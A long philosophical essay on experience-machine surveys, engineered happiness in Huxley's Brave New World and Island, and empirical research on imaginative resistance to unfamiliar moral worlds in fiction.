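Rowland thinks the Boris case tests the wrong thing. Life in the machine would be much more pleasant for Boris than reality, so you could recommend it while believing that reality matters too, just as you could recommend a well-paid job without believing that only money matters. The difference between De Brigard's prison and Monaco groups fits this view, because people who value both pleasure and reality would find Monaco much more tempting than prison.

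To isolate the value of reality, Rowland rewrote the case so that Boris would be equally happy in the machine or in reality, and gave it to 81 people online. Seventy-three, or 90%, chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

| The choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's 1974 machine | 79 | 16% |
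| Stay in a simulation or go to prison | 24 | 87% |
| Stay in a simulation or be rich in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| A better machine, family still outside | 140 | 42% |
| A better machine, family in machines too | 101 | 68% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes Rowland for not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say. Rowland replies that people with no preference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. Most explained their choice by saying that reality matters in itself.

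Weijers and Nicholls have a better objection, which they call the "freebie problem". If two lives feel the same and one of them is also real, you should choose the real one unless you are completely certain that reality is worthless. In their example, both lives score 7 out of 10 for experience, but the real life scores 9 for contact with reality and the machine life scores 1. Suppose you're 99% sure that only experience counts, and you give the remaining 1% to the view that a life's value is the average of its two scores.

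Real life: 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 8 = 7.01

Machine life: 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 4 = 6.97

You should choose reality, even though you're almost certain that hedonism is true. But if the machine life scored 8 for experience, its total would be about 7.97, and you should plug in. So we can't tell from Rowland's 90% whether people care deeply about reality or just see no reason to give it up when they would gain no pleasure by doing so. People's written explanations suggest that many do care about it, but don't show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

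Smith doubts that surveys can settle the matter, partly because respondents don't face the choice themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people may judge more clearly when they aren't frightened. That is plausible when the question is what is good for us, but it makes the surveys less useful for predicting who would plug in. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, looks at real behaviour and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But they know that these worlds are virtual, and the friends they make there are real people.

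### What is left of Nozick's conclusion

People's original refusals to enter the experience machine are much weaker evidence against hedonism than philosophers once thought. Weijers listed 28 scholars who treated the thought experiment as refuting hedonism, but the share of people choosing the machine ranges from 10% to 87% depending on the details of the scenario. A textbook that reports only the first survey question makes the intuition look far more stable than it is.

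The experiments don't show that hedonism is true either. If only experience mattered, and people judged the cases correctly, everyone would send Boris into the machine. About 45% didn't, even after Weijers had tried to remove the main biases. He concludes that his version provides no strong evidence for or against theories that say only experience matters. The sample of 82 people is also too small to show that a majority would choose the machine.

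Nozick's more modest claim, that something matters to us besides experience, has held up better. A story without the machine also supports it. Nozick describes a person who is proud of their art and of what they believe is a loving family, but their friends secretly laugh at the art, their partner is unfaithful and their children detest them. They never find out. Few of us would want this life for our own children, however happy it felt. The story involves no technology that could break down, and the person isn't leaving one life for another. But it adds betrayal, which might affect our judgement, and the freebie problem applies again if we compare this life with an equally happy one that isn't based on lies. So most people probably value reality to some extent, but how much happiness they would or should give up for it remains open.

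According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, K. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a world in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that produces constant, heroin-like pleasure but no simulated world. Only 5.3% thought this was a good future that we should want to achieve. Inglis considers this a refutation of hedonism, but her case differs from Nozick's experience machine in several ways at once. It involves everyone instead of one person, it resembles drug addiction, and it has no friends, music or projects, even simulated ones. To find out which differences people object to, researchers would have to change them one at a time and ask again.

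## What Brave New World shows about engineered happiness

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is the best-known story about a world like the one Inglis described, where everyone feels good all the time. Critics of biotechnology often cite it as a reason to distrust engineered happiness.

### The World State

*Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) is set in London more than 600 years after Henry Ford's Model T. A World State governs almost everyone and has ended war, disease and visible old age. Technicians grow people in bottles and sort them into five castes, from Alphas, who run things, down to Epsilons, who do the most menial work. They keep the lower castes unintelligent by depriving the embryos of oxygen, and can split one egg into as many as 96 identical workers.

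Conditioning then makes people like the lives they have to lead. The director of the hatchery says the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do". Nurses let eight-month-old babies of the Delta caste crawl towards books and roses, then set off sirens and give them electric shocks. After 200 such lessons, the children will hate books and flowers for life. While young Betas sleep, voices under their pillows tell them how glad they are to be Betas.

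Lower-caste adults do seven and a half hours of easy work a day. Afterwards they play games that need expensive equipment, have casual sex, and go to the "feelies", films that viewers can also feel. Nobody has a family, and "mother" is a dirty word. If anything upsets them, they take a drug called soma. The government bans old books, including Shakespeare, and stops scientists from questioning accepted theory. It sends Alphas who become too independent to live on remote islands with others like them.

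John, known as the Savage, grew up outside this system on a reservation in New Mexico, where he read Shakespeare. In London he throws away the Deltas' soma, and the police take him to Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe. Mond, who has also read Shakespeare, agrees that *Othello* is better than the feelies, but says that society had to give up high art for happiness and stability. As a young physicist, Mond had to choose between continuing his research in exile and a career in government, and he sometimes regrets giving up the research. The Savage says he wants God, poetry, danger and freedom. Mond answers that he is claiming the right to be unhappy, along with the right to cancer, hunger and torture. "I claim them all," says the Savage, who later kills himself.

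### The argument against engineered happiness

Leon Kass (2000), in *Aldous Huxley Brave New World*, grants that the World State has achieved almost universal contentment, but says that its people have only a "stunted humanity". Kass, a bioethicist, later chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2002), in *Our Posthuman Future*, finds the book more challenging than George Orwell's *1984*, because in Huxley's world everyone gets what they want. Their argument goes roughly like this:

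1. Nearly everyone in the World State is content.
2. The World State is a bad society.
3. So contentment isn't enough to make a society good.
4. Biotechnology could lead us to a similar society.
5. So we have reason to restrict it.

Step 3 follows from the first two, even though Huxley made the World State up. But it is only the modest claim that happiness isn't enough to make a society good. That doesn't give us a reason to be suspicious of happiness, just as we have no reason to be suspicious of food because it isn't enough either.

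Step 4 is Kass's forecast that we could reach the same condition without any World Controllers, by freely choosing health, comfort and pleasure. He repeated it in *The New Republic* (2001) when arguing against human cloning. Blackford (2003), in *Who's Afraid of the Brave New World?*, accepts that we should avoid such a society but can't find a mechanism by which cloning would lead to it. He argues that cloning would be expensive, would appeal mainly to infertile couples, and wouldn't make anyone's emotions shallower. Kass points to resemblances between Huxley's world and ours, such as Prozac and MTV. Blackford replies that the Controllers designed their society to be pleasant, so some real improvements are bound to resemble it.

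Even the first premise is doubtful. Fukuyama writes that "no one is hurt" in this world, but nurses give babies electric shocks in the second chapter, and technicians deliberately damage embryos. Bernard Marx, a discontented Alpha, begs on his knees not to be sent to Iceland. Even a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, could object to all this.

### Removing one feature at a time

The World State keeps its citizens content, but it also has many bad features. Hofstadter recommends varying the details of a thought experiment, so each version below changes some of those features while keeping the citizens as content as they are in the book. The reactions are guesses, and checking them would require a survey.

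If machines did the menial work and nobody damaged embryos to create the lower castes, much of the revulsion at Brave New World would probably disappear. The Savage asks Mond whether happiness has to be "quite so bad as those twins". Damaging someone's brain to produce a docile worker is an injury even if the worker never resents it, and you can object to it whatever you think about contentment. But Kass also complains that the people in the novel don't read, think, love or govern themselves, and that complaint would still apply.

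Removing deception would probably make less difference. The Controllers hide history and old books, but the director cheerfully explains the conditioning to a group of students, who take notes and admire it. Kass says the citizens wouldn't care if they knew they were dehumanised.

**Coercion.** The government could easily do without exile and riot police. Conditioning babies is a bigger problem, because they can't agree to it. Suppose the conditioning stops too, and people who grew up free to live otherwise still settle on soma, games and casual sex. Many readers would find these lives shallow, but might feel roughly as they do about a holiday resort they wouldn't choose. Removing coercion may well weaken their revulsion more than any other change. If so, this is a problem for Kass, who predicts that free people will make these choices but uses readers' horror at a coercive society as evidence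 against a voluntary one.

Lifting the World State's ban on art and free science would matter only if people grew up able to enjoy them. Deltas, for example, scream at the sight of a book. Blackford thinks the worst thing about the World State is that its people have shallow emotions and no access to what John Stuart Mill called the higher pleasures. If they could write tragedies, do research and fall in love while remaining content, much of his objection would disappear. Mond says this is impossible because nobody can write tragedies without social instability. He may be right about writing them, but he seems able to appreciate *Othello* in a stable society.

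These features are hard to vary separately because infant conditioning supports nearly all of them. To find out whether contentment itself repels us, we'd have to remove all four at once and imagine free, well-informed people with undamaged brains, who have art and science and are nearly always content. It's hard to see what would be horrible about that, unless you agree with the Savage that people need to suffer.

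### Strange customs and a disappointing drug

The sameness and strangeness that Karnofsky finds in utopias are especially strong in *Brave New World*. He quotes a scene in which a boy admits that he once had to wait nearly four weeks for a girl, and calls the feeling "horrible". The characters talk stiffly and dismiss ordinary emotions as if they were diseases. In her 2007 introduction to the novel, Margaret Atwood observes that many of the jokes turn Victorian morals upside down. Thrift becomes a duty to spend, for example, and monogamy becomes bad manners.

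Some of the dislike may therefore be a reaction to unfamiliar customs. Karnofsky points out that many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, and he thinks the changes in sexual norms have been good on balance, partly because people who want monogamy can still have it. But Mond's government manufactures identical people on purpose, so the sameness in the book isn't just a side effect of describing a utopia in a few hundred pages. A real World State would be just as homogeneous.

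David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, objects to soma, the drug in Brave New World. In an essay on HedWeb, he calls it a "very one-dimensional euphoriant" and says it brings no insight, empathy or personal growth, and doesn't even reconcile Bernard to his position in life. Pearce says Huxley gave his society features "calculated to alienate his audience" when he could have imagined drugs that made people more like their ideal selves, conditioning that supported a more attractive way of life, and biotechnology that gave everyone great intelligence.

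Pearce proposes raising everyone's normal level of happiness while keeping the differences between better and worse experiences. People would still respond to bad news, but their worst moments would feel better than our best ones. He thinks they would also be harder to control, whereas the rulers in the novel use soma to keep people quiet. According to HedWeb, low mood encourages people to submit, so improving everyone's mood would tend to undermine authority.

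This is a good reply to anyone who treats *Brave New World* as a test of all engineered happiness, since Huxley depicted only a poor version. It's a weaker reply to step 3, because a claim that contentment is always enough has to cover soma too. Pearce also complains that soma produces "shallow" and "unempathetic" well-being. If he means only that deeper happiness would feel better, he can still hold that feelings are all that matter. But if he means that empathy and insight are worth having for their own sake, he agrees with Kass that contentment isn't enough. The better drugs he imagines are as fictional as soma, so we can't yet tell whether anyone could make them.

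### The Cyprus experiment

When the Savage asks why the state doesn't make everyone an Alpha, Mond answers with an experiment he calls "convincing". The Controllers cleared Cyprus of its inhabitants and settled 22,000 Alphas there with farms and factories. The Alphas neglected the land, went on strike, and schemed to avoid the low-grade jobs. Within six years they were fighting a civil war, and after 19,000 had died, the survivors asked the Controllers to take over again.

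Within the novel, the Cyprus experiment is at least some evidence that a society made up only of Alphas would collapse. But Huxley invented the result, and he could just as easily have written that the Alphas drew up a rota and lived in peace. Readers who conclude that a real society of highly able people would collapse are generalising from fictional evidence. That mistake is especially easy to make here because Mond presents the story as a scientific result, with a date and a death toll.

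The Cyprus experiment would be weak evidence even if it had happened. It was a single trial, and the state had raised these Alphas to expect Alpha work. Mond also admits that his government has thousands of unused plans for labour-saving machines and could synthesise all its food. With that technology, the Alphas might have had very little drudgery to fight over.

Mond describes a second experiment, in which the government gave all of Ireland a four-hour working day. People became restless and took more soma. Skinner's characters in *Walden Two* work about the same hours and flourish. Huxley and Skinner disagreed, and neither novel can show who was right. Mond's stories are more useful as hypotheses than as evidence. To find out whether able people can share dull work peacefully, we could study real communities that have tried it.

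### Wants that fit the circumstances

Mond says that his citizens "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". The second claim gives us a reason to be less impressed by the first. An *adaptive preference* is one shaped by limited options or conditioning, so satisfying it may not show that a life is good.

The social theorist Jon Elster discussed such preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), which takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides, without learning anything new about them, that they must be sour. Elster distinguished this unconscious adjustment from deliberate manipulation by other people, which is closer to what happens in Huxley's nurseries.

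The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. People who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want very little and to take pleasure in small mercies, so their reported happiness can hide how badly off they are. Martha Nussbaum describes severely malnourished women in rural India who had apparently felt no anger about their condition until they learned about it from a government programme. Both conclude that we should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they feel.

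This applies easily to Epsilons, whose brains the technicians have damaged. It's harder to apply to Lenina Crowne, a contented hatchery worker who is healthy and has plenty of food and company. A doctor can tell that someone is malnourished without asking what they want, but we can't call Lenina deprived without deciding which of the things she lacks are important. Schermer (2007), in *Brave New World versus Island*, argues that Lenina's problem is that she has almost no ability to question her society's values. Because she fully shares those values, Schermer adds, she isn't betraying her true self when she takes soma.

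Conditioning can't discredit a preference by itself, because everyone's upbringing shapes what they want. The Savage's own ideals come from Shakespeare and the reservation's religion, and they lead him to pray all night with his arms stretched out until he nearly faints from the pain. It seems fairer to ask whether people would keep a preference after learning where it came from and trying the alternatives.

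Mill proposed a test of this kind for pleasures: ask people who know both sorts which they prefer. Three of Huxley's characters know something of both ways of life. The Savage chooses hardship. His mother Linda, who came from the World State and was stranded on the reservation, goes back to London and spends the rest of her life on soma. Mond chooses to serve other people's happiness but misses physics. Even if they agreed, their agreement would prove nothing, because Huxley decided what each would prefer.

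### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers commonly divide theories of what makes a life go well for the person living it into three kinds.

Most citizens of the World State do well by the standard of hedonism, possibly better than most people today. A hedonist can still criticise the electric shocks and the mediocre drug, and say that a much better society is possible. But the hedonist will probably reject the second premise if "bad" means that the citizens' lives are bad for them. *Things Go Wrong*, a page that credits the site huxley.net, takes this side and says that anyone who thinks universal bliss is inherently wrong is relying on "obscure metaphysics".

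On a *desire theory*, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. The citizens do extremely well if we count the share of their desires they satisfy, but less well if we count the number. Suppose Lenina has 20 desires and satisfies them all, while a restless novelist has 100 and satisfies 60. Lenina satisfies a larger share, but the novelist satisfies three times as many. Some desire theories count only what people would want if they were fully informed. These theories might give us grounds to criticise Lenina's life, but an Epsilon may be unable to understand the information, and someone who could understand it would be a very different person.

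According to an *objective-list theory*, some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Typical lists include knowledge, friendship, love and achievement. By this standard the citizens' lives go badly, and Kass's complaint that they don't read, think or love is more or less such a list. But a reader who already holds this theory doesn't need the novel to show that contentment isn't enough, and a committed hedonist can answer that the lives only look bad.

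Huxley sometimes gives readers a reason to object that doesn't depend on which theory they hold. The director explains that the state once taught the lower castes to love flowers so that they would spend money on trips to the country. But people who enjoy primroses don't buy much else, so the state taught them to hate nature and love sports that need elaborate equipment. It took away a harmless free pleasure to keep factories busy, and a hedonist should mind that as much as anyone. The ban on free science is also a problem on every theory, because it makes it very hard for anyone to find out if the Controllers are wrong about what makes people happy.

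Another good reason comes near the end, when Bernard and Helmholtz say goodbye to the Savage before going into exile. They are sad because they love each other, and Huxley writes that this makes them happy too. The scene lets readers compare a real friendship with the pleasant company in the rest of the book. Readers can value that friendship for the happiness it brings, as hedonists would, or for its own sake.

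At other points, the novel's arguments can't settle the matter, and readers have to rely on what they already believe. The Savage suggests that a man enjoying himself in a comfortable chair may be degraded by his pleasures. Mond asks what position the man has been degraded from, since he is perfect by the World State's standards, and says that you have "to stick to one set of postulates". The Savage quotes Shakespeare to argue that a thing's value doesn't depend only on who wants it. Neither gives the other a reason to change his starting point. Fukuyama recognises this difficulty, and says that the verdict on Huxley's world depends on how important we think human nature is as a source of values. He defends his own answer with arguments about biology and politics that the novel can't provide.

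### Huxley's second thoughts

In a 1946 foreword, Huxley regretted giving the Savage only two choices, an insane utopia and a primitive village. As Schermer summarises it, he would have added a third community, with a decentralised economy and co-operative politics, where science served people rather than people serving science. Atwood notes that the original book already had a third option, since the exiles on Iceland could live among other independent thinkers. Mond won't let the Savage join them. Readers who feel they must choose between soma and typhoid are accepting a choice that Huxley came to think was too narrow.

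Huxley described something like his third community in *Island* (1962). On the Pacific island of Pala, people have lived well for 120 years by combining Buddhist ideas with Western science. They raise children in groups of families, work as much as they need to, and accept suffering and death as part of life. One of the island's doctors says, "Our wish is to be happy, our ambition to be fully human." The islanders also condition their children, assign jobs by physique and temperament, and use hypnosis and a drug called moksha-medicine. Most people take the drug only a few times a year, to understand themselves and other people better, which is almost the opposite of soma's purpose.

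Pala, the society in Huxley's *Island*, also uses drugs and conditioning, so readers who like it can't consistently reject the World State just for using them. They must object to how the World State's rulers use them, or to something else. But the two novels differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show which difference matters, and some readers may approve of Pala mainly because Huxley so clearly does.

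Schermer found that none of the books and articles that cite *Brave New World* to warn about enhancement also cite *Island*. She doesn't think either book is more realistic, but recommends taking both possibilities seriously. She also notes that each society has only one accepted view of the good life and hardly any dissenters. In *Island*, the main dissenter is the crown prince, who objects to the drug and finally betrays Pala to a neighbouring ruler who wants its oil.

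## Why readers refuse to imagine some moral worlds

Huxley expects readers to be appalled when nurses in *Brave New World* give babies electric shocks. If he had added, in his own voice, that the nurses were doing the right thing, readers would probably have refused to accept this even as a fact about the story, though they had accepted bottled embryos on his word.

In the standard example, given by the philosopher Kendall Walton in 1994, a narrator says that "in killing her baby, Giselda did the right thing" because the baby was a girl. An author can make dragons exist in a story just by writing that they do, but most readers won't accept that Giselda did the right thing. Readers show *imaginative resistance* when they struggle or refuse to accept a story's claim that something is right because they think it is wrong.

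A very good future might have some values that we now think are wrong. If readers can't or won't imagine that those values are right, they'll reject a society that holds them, whether or not it is good.

### From Hume to Giselda

David Hume noticed the problem in his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* quotes. He had no trouble with old poems in which princesses fetch water from the spring and kings cook their own dinners. But when a poet described vicious behaviour without any blame, Hume wrote, "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments." He objected to the missing blame, so a poem that condemned the same behaviour wouldn't have bothered him. He said both that he couldn't share the poet's attitude and that he shouldn't, and philosophers still disagree about which reason matters more.

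Richard Moran named this refusal "imaginative resistance" in 1994. He imagined a *Macbeth* in which Duncan's murder happens exactly as Shakespeare wrote it, but is unfortunate only because it interferes with Macbeth's sleep. In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000), Gendler asked why such worlds are so much harder to imagine than other invented ones. She observed that readers suddenly become aware of the narrator, take the moral claim as somebody's opinion, and want to reply, "That's what you think."

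Campbell, Kidder and colleagues found a similar pattern in three studies, with 176, 167 and 210 participants. Whatever the author claimed, people resisted the idea that a harmful act was acceptable in the world of a story, but not the idea that the person doing the harm *thought* it was acceptable.

This refusal is a serious problem for anyone who writes about a good society with unfamiliar values. The author writes that the society is good, and readers conclude only that its citizens think so. A society whose citizens wrongly believe it is ideal is a typical dystopia, so readers can interpret an intended utopia as a dystopia.

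### Four questions about one sentence

Brian Weatherson separated several puzzles in 2004 with a story called "Death on a Freeway". Jack and Jill are arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. A driver called Craig blames them for the traffic jam and shoots them, and other cars drive over their bodies. The story ends by stating that Craig did the right thing, because they should have argued somewhere else. We can ask:

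- Is it true *in the story* that Craig did the right thing? Authors normally decide what is true in their stories.
- Can readers imagine that he did the right thing?
- Why does the last sentence jar, when the rest of the story doesn't?
- Does the sentence make the story worse as a piece of fiction?

Readers can easily confuse imagining something with accepting that it happens in a story. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, separate the two using Oedipus, who discovers that his lover is his mother. If you read a plot summary on Wikipedia, you can accept that this happens in the story without imagining it. You can also imagine what would have happened if he had never found out, without thinking it is part of the story.

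Similarly, a reader can accept that a future society is good within a novel without imagining its values as right. Such a reader hasn't yet tested how the society would seem from the inside. The other two questions also matter, because a reader might mistake annoyance at a clumsy sentence for a moral objection to the society.

### Whether readers are unable to imagine it

Walton's explanation is that whether an act is right depends on other facts about it, and that we can't imagine this dependence being different from how we think it is. A novelist can decide that Craig had a gun and that the traffic was bad, but can't separately decide whether the shooting was right. Weatherson's *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility* extends this to other claims that hold *in virtue of* more basic facts. If a story describes the basic facts, some of them must make the higher-level claim true, and nothing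 in Craig's story could make the shooting right.

This account also predicts that readers will resist claims that have nothing to do with morality. Weatherson invented a version of *Don Quixote* in which the hero's favourite piece of furniture is a television that is practically indistinguishable from a knife. Walton's example is a feeble knock-knock joke that the author insists is hilarious. Stephen Yablo adds a five-fingered maple leaf that is supposedly oval. Yablo thinks that whether a word like "oval" or "right" applies depends on how the thing strikes *us*, even if everyone in the story sees it differently.

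If Walton, Weatherson or Yablo is correct, a reader's refusal mostly shows what the reader already believes about right and wrong. The reader would refuse just as firmly if those beliefs were mistaken.

Gendler objects that people can imagine impossible things. In her story "The Tower of Goldbach", twelve both is and isn't the sum of five and seven, and she thinks readers can manage this by attending to one part of the story at a time. The experiments don't support her very well. In *Impossible or improbable* (2016), Jennifer Barnes and Jessica Black asked people to rate how easily they could imagine briefly described worlds. Worlds with a different morality were harder to imagine than those with unlikely events, but easier than those containing a contradiction. Black, in *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, reports that people found Gendler's arithmetic at least as difficult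 as the Giselda example. A brief description may be a harsh test, though, since Gendler wrote a whole story to make the contradiction easier to follow.

Barnes and Black also asked people to choose whether the morally different worlds were impossible or only improbable. A significant majority chose improbable, although people who had rated these worlds as hard to imagine as the scale allowed tended to choose impossible. So the claim that nobody can imagine such worlds seems too strong.

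Some moral worlds may seem impossible partly because readers judge them quickly. In an experiment described in TheScienceBreaker, people judged what was possible for someone facing a problem. When they had to answer fast, they called immoral solutions impossible almost 40% of the time. This habit is usually helpful, because immoral solutions are rarely good, but it could mislead someone judging an unfamiliar society.

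### Whether readers are unwilling

Gendler's own explanation is that we could imagine that Giselda did right but don't want to. Readers bring facts about the real world into a realistic story and take others away from it. You might learn the symptoms of a thyroid disease from a novel about San Francisco doctors, for example. When a narrator approves of killing a baby girl, readers suspect that the author wants them to take away this attitude too, and they refuse.

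That suspicion has some basis, since readers do pick up false claims planted in stories, but there is much less evidence that stories change people's broad values.

Black's results partly support Gendler. In two large studies, people were less willing than able to imagine worlds with a different morality, but about as willing as able to imagine fantasy worlds. However, the gap was nearly as large for dystopian worlds, such as one in which wolves roam the towns of England, even though an author who describes those wolves isn't trying to change anyone's moral views. Black suggests that people may dislike what social collapse would mean morally. They may also find wolves unpleasant to think about, and some of their unwillingness to imagine Giselda's world could come from the same kind of unpleasantness. Black and Barnes also found that people who are easily disgusted tend to report more resistance.

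If readers resist some moral worlds because they distrust authors, they should find those worlds easier to imagine when they write the story themselves. Black and Barnes (2020), in *Morality and the imagination*, asked participants to describe a world in which Giselda did the right thing, a dystopian world, and a fantasy world. Participants wrote more about Giselda's world than about the other two, but were more likely to think they had failed to describe it. Distrust of authors therefore can't be the whole explanation, though people might also be reluctant to persuade themselves of something they find repulsive.

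### Changing the facts to excuse the act

Some philosophers deny that there is anything special to explain. Cain Todd argues that the famous examples are crude inventions without the context that real fiction provides. Black's experience gives him some support. She spent hours looking for short examples in published fiction and found only one explicit enough to use, in Haruki Murakami's *1Q84*. But if readers hate such sentences, authors have reason to avoid them, so their rarity doesn't show that resistance is unreal.

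Kathleen Stock argues that readers would stop resisting if they had the right context. If every girl in Giselda's town faced unspeakable slavery if she lived, it would be easier to imagine that Giselda did right, but only because she would have a different reason. Many people could excuse a desperate mercy killing without changing their values or imagining that being a girl is itself a reason for a baby to die.

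People readily invent excuses of this kind. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes experiments about an airline passenger who refuses to sit next to a Muslim man and tells the stewardess to move him. Participants typically rated the acceptability of such actions at about 5 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then completed the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if…" and judged the actions again, given the circumstances they had imagined. Their ratings rose to about 45 to 50.

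In the first experiment in Tepe and Byrne (2022), *Cognitive processes in imaginative moral shifts*, some of the 186 participants had only 20 seconds to read about an action and think of an excuse for it, yet their judgements still shifted. A control group wrote a short title for each action instead and continued to condemn it. Participants mostly imagined different facts, for example that a Muslim man in one scenario had been rude or threatening, and rarely imagined a world with very different norms.

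These participants were following instructions, so we don't know how often readers invent excuses unprompted. But a reader who says they have no trouble accepting a future society's strange customs may have added a reason that makes them acceptable by present standards. That reader, too, has changed the society, making it look better.

### Aztec sacrifice and a yellow painting

Genre also affects what readers will accept. Liao and colleagues gave University of Michigan students a story in the style of a Greek myth. In it, Hippolytos tricks Larisa into eating a magic mint leaf that binds her to him forever, and Zeus declares the trick just. The more strongly students personally disapproved of the trick, the less likely they were to accept that it was right in the story (a correlation of 0.50) and the harder they found it to imagine that it was right (0.39).

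The researchers also asked 33 of the students how familiar they were with Greek mythology. Those who were more familiar with it found it easier to accept that the trick was right in the story (0.52) and to imagine it (0.54). Perhaps they were used to worlds in which a god's command makes something right. Both figures are quite uncertain because the group was so small.

In a second experiment, 30 people read two versions of a story in which a mother gives up her newborn daughter for sacrifice. One was supposedly from a police drama set in Texas in 2010, and the other from an Aztec creation myth. Participants rated their agreement that, in the world of the story, the mother did the right thing, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.03 for the police drama and 4.17 for the myth. In both versions, most people agreed that the mother *believed* she was doing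 right.

Liao and colleagues conclude that resistance is real and that genre influences it. The difference between the stories is clear, but a rating of 4.17 is barely above the neutral point of 4, so readers hadn't really embraced infant sacrifice. They may also have assumed that sacrifices work in an Aztec myth. If killing one child brings back the sun and saves everyone else, a reader could approve for familiar moral reasons. The result may therefore show that genre changes what readers take to be the facts of the story, rather than helping them imagine a different morality.

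Most philosophers assumed that moral claims are harder to imagine than odd factual ones. Kim, Kneer and Stuart, in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, suspected that the moral examples were just weirder than the factual ones. To test this, they had 845 people each read one of 24 scenarios. In one group of scenarios, Picasso's greatest student leaves a single painting, a canvas covered in the yellow of the McDonald's arches. Depending on the version, the painting is anything from "somewhat beautiful" to one of the most beautiful works ever made.

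Participants rated how unusual and surprising the claim was, and how different a world would have to be from ours for the claim to be true. Kim and colleagues averaged these ratings into a "weirdness" score. They then calculated how much of the variation in people's answers the score explained, and how much more they could explain by also knowing whether the claim was evaluative (about morality, humour or beauty) or descriptive.

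| Question | Explained by weirdness | Added by type of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true in the story? | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| How hard is it to imagine? | 27.0% | 1.9% |
| Is it possible to imagine? | 24.2% | 2.6% |

So people treat claims about value differently when deciding what is true in a story, but how hard a claim is to imagine depends much more on how weird it is than on whether it is about value. Only one of the three evaluative topics was moral, so this is a limited test of cases like Giselda. Still, stories about the distant future are likely to be weird in many harmless ways, so a reader who struggles to imagine that a future custom is good may only be reacting to how unusual it is.

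### Why authors stay in familiar moral worlds

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Why We Fight Over Fiction* that authors avoid this difficulty by rarely writing about unfamiliar moral worlds. A writer can describe a city street in a few words, but describing a swirling eleven-dimensional space would take pages and bore most readers. Authors write human-like aliens for much the same reason. Hanson thinks authors keep even closer to the familiar when it comes to morality, because readers want stories that help them examine and affirm their moral views.

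Hanson thinks audiences dislike worlds where important actions have no obvious moral meaning. Stories can still include hard choices. Viewers of *The Sopranos* may be unsure whom to side with, but they know how to judge murder and betrayal. He thinks this dislike explains why *Star Wars* is basically a Western with more gadgets, and why a story written today feels more comfortable set in the 1920s than in the 2020s. We have had a century to settle our views on women's suffrage, so we immediately know what to think of a character who opposes it.

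According to Hanson, this also makes science fiction turn people against the future. It is easy to write a gripping story about a nuclear rocket that spreads radioactivity around its launch site, because readers already know that poisoning people is wrong. It is much harder to describe the civilisation that such rockets might let people build across the solar system, and harder still to show how its people would come to think about right and wrong.

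*People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others* similarly observes that popular fictional worlds often break physical laws but tend to keep moral rules much like ours. Hanson offers examples instead of a count, and there are exceptions. Black says Ursula Le Guin's *The Left Hand of Darkness*, for instance, could make readers more accepting of gender fluidity. But if Hanson is right about most books, readers get very little practice at judging good societies whose values differ from their own.

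It isn't clear that more science fiction would help. Bisk (2025) summarises an experiment in which Black and Barnes had 221 people watch either science fiction or realistic television. Overall, they found no evidence that the two affected moral imagination differently. People who were more engaged in the science fiction showed more moral imagination afterwards, but they may have had more to begin with.

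### Eutopia is scary

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky says we should expect a good future to shock us, unlike a utopia, which he calls "reassuring, unsurprising, and dull." He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. By the same reasoning, a much better future would disturb us *because* it was better, even if it had no hidden flaw.

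Karnofsky complains that utopias sound alien. Yudkowsky goes further. He thinks authors fail partly because they try to make their ideal societies feel safe and comforting, and so leave out the changes that would make the biggest difference.

Yudkowsky tried to do better by inventing a world in which he would feel out of place. Whenever he thought of an arguably good idea that offended him, he added it. He loves the idea of science as public knowledge, so in this world people hide the textbooks, and talking about science in public is as rude as giving away the ending of a film. To his surprise, he found the result more attractive than any of his serious proposals, and he began to think that abolishing textbooks might be a good idea.

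Perhaps Yudkowsky discovered that some of his values were only habits. Or perhaps he had spent so long in a world he invented that he stopped questioning it, as absorbed readers tend to do. He worries about this himself and calls the world dangerously seductive. An experiment could test whether people would learn more science without textbooks, but his change of mind isn't evidence either way. One commenter immediately suggested a milder version, in which people would treat textbooks like video game guides and consult them only when stuck. That would be easier to accept, but it differs from the world that shocked Yudkowsky.

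Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying non sequiturs, since nearly all possible changes would make things worse and only a few discomforts come from improvement. The shock readers feel at Giselda's world is therefore not a sign that its morality is right.

### Whether refusal can distinguish error from progress

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 out of every 100 unfamiliar values would be better than ours, and that readers refuse to accept 80% of the better ones and 90% of the worse ones. They would refuse 4 of the 5 better values and about 86 of the 95 worse ones, so about 4.5% of the values they refused would be improvements. That is close to the 5% among all the unfamiliar values, so a refusal is only weak evidence that a value is worse than ours. Readers in this example are usually right to refuse because most of the unfamiliar values are worse,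 even though they are poor at telling which ones are.

The starting figure could be much higher for values that a free and well-informed society had kept through long argument and experience. If half of those values were improvements, about 47% of the ones readers refused would be improvements. A novelist can't justify the higher figure just by calling a fictional society free and well informed, but it might apply to a real society of that kind.

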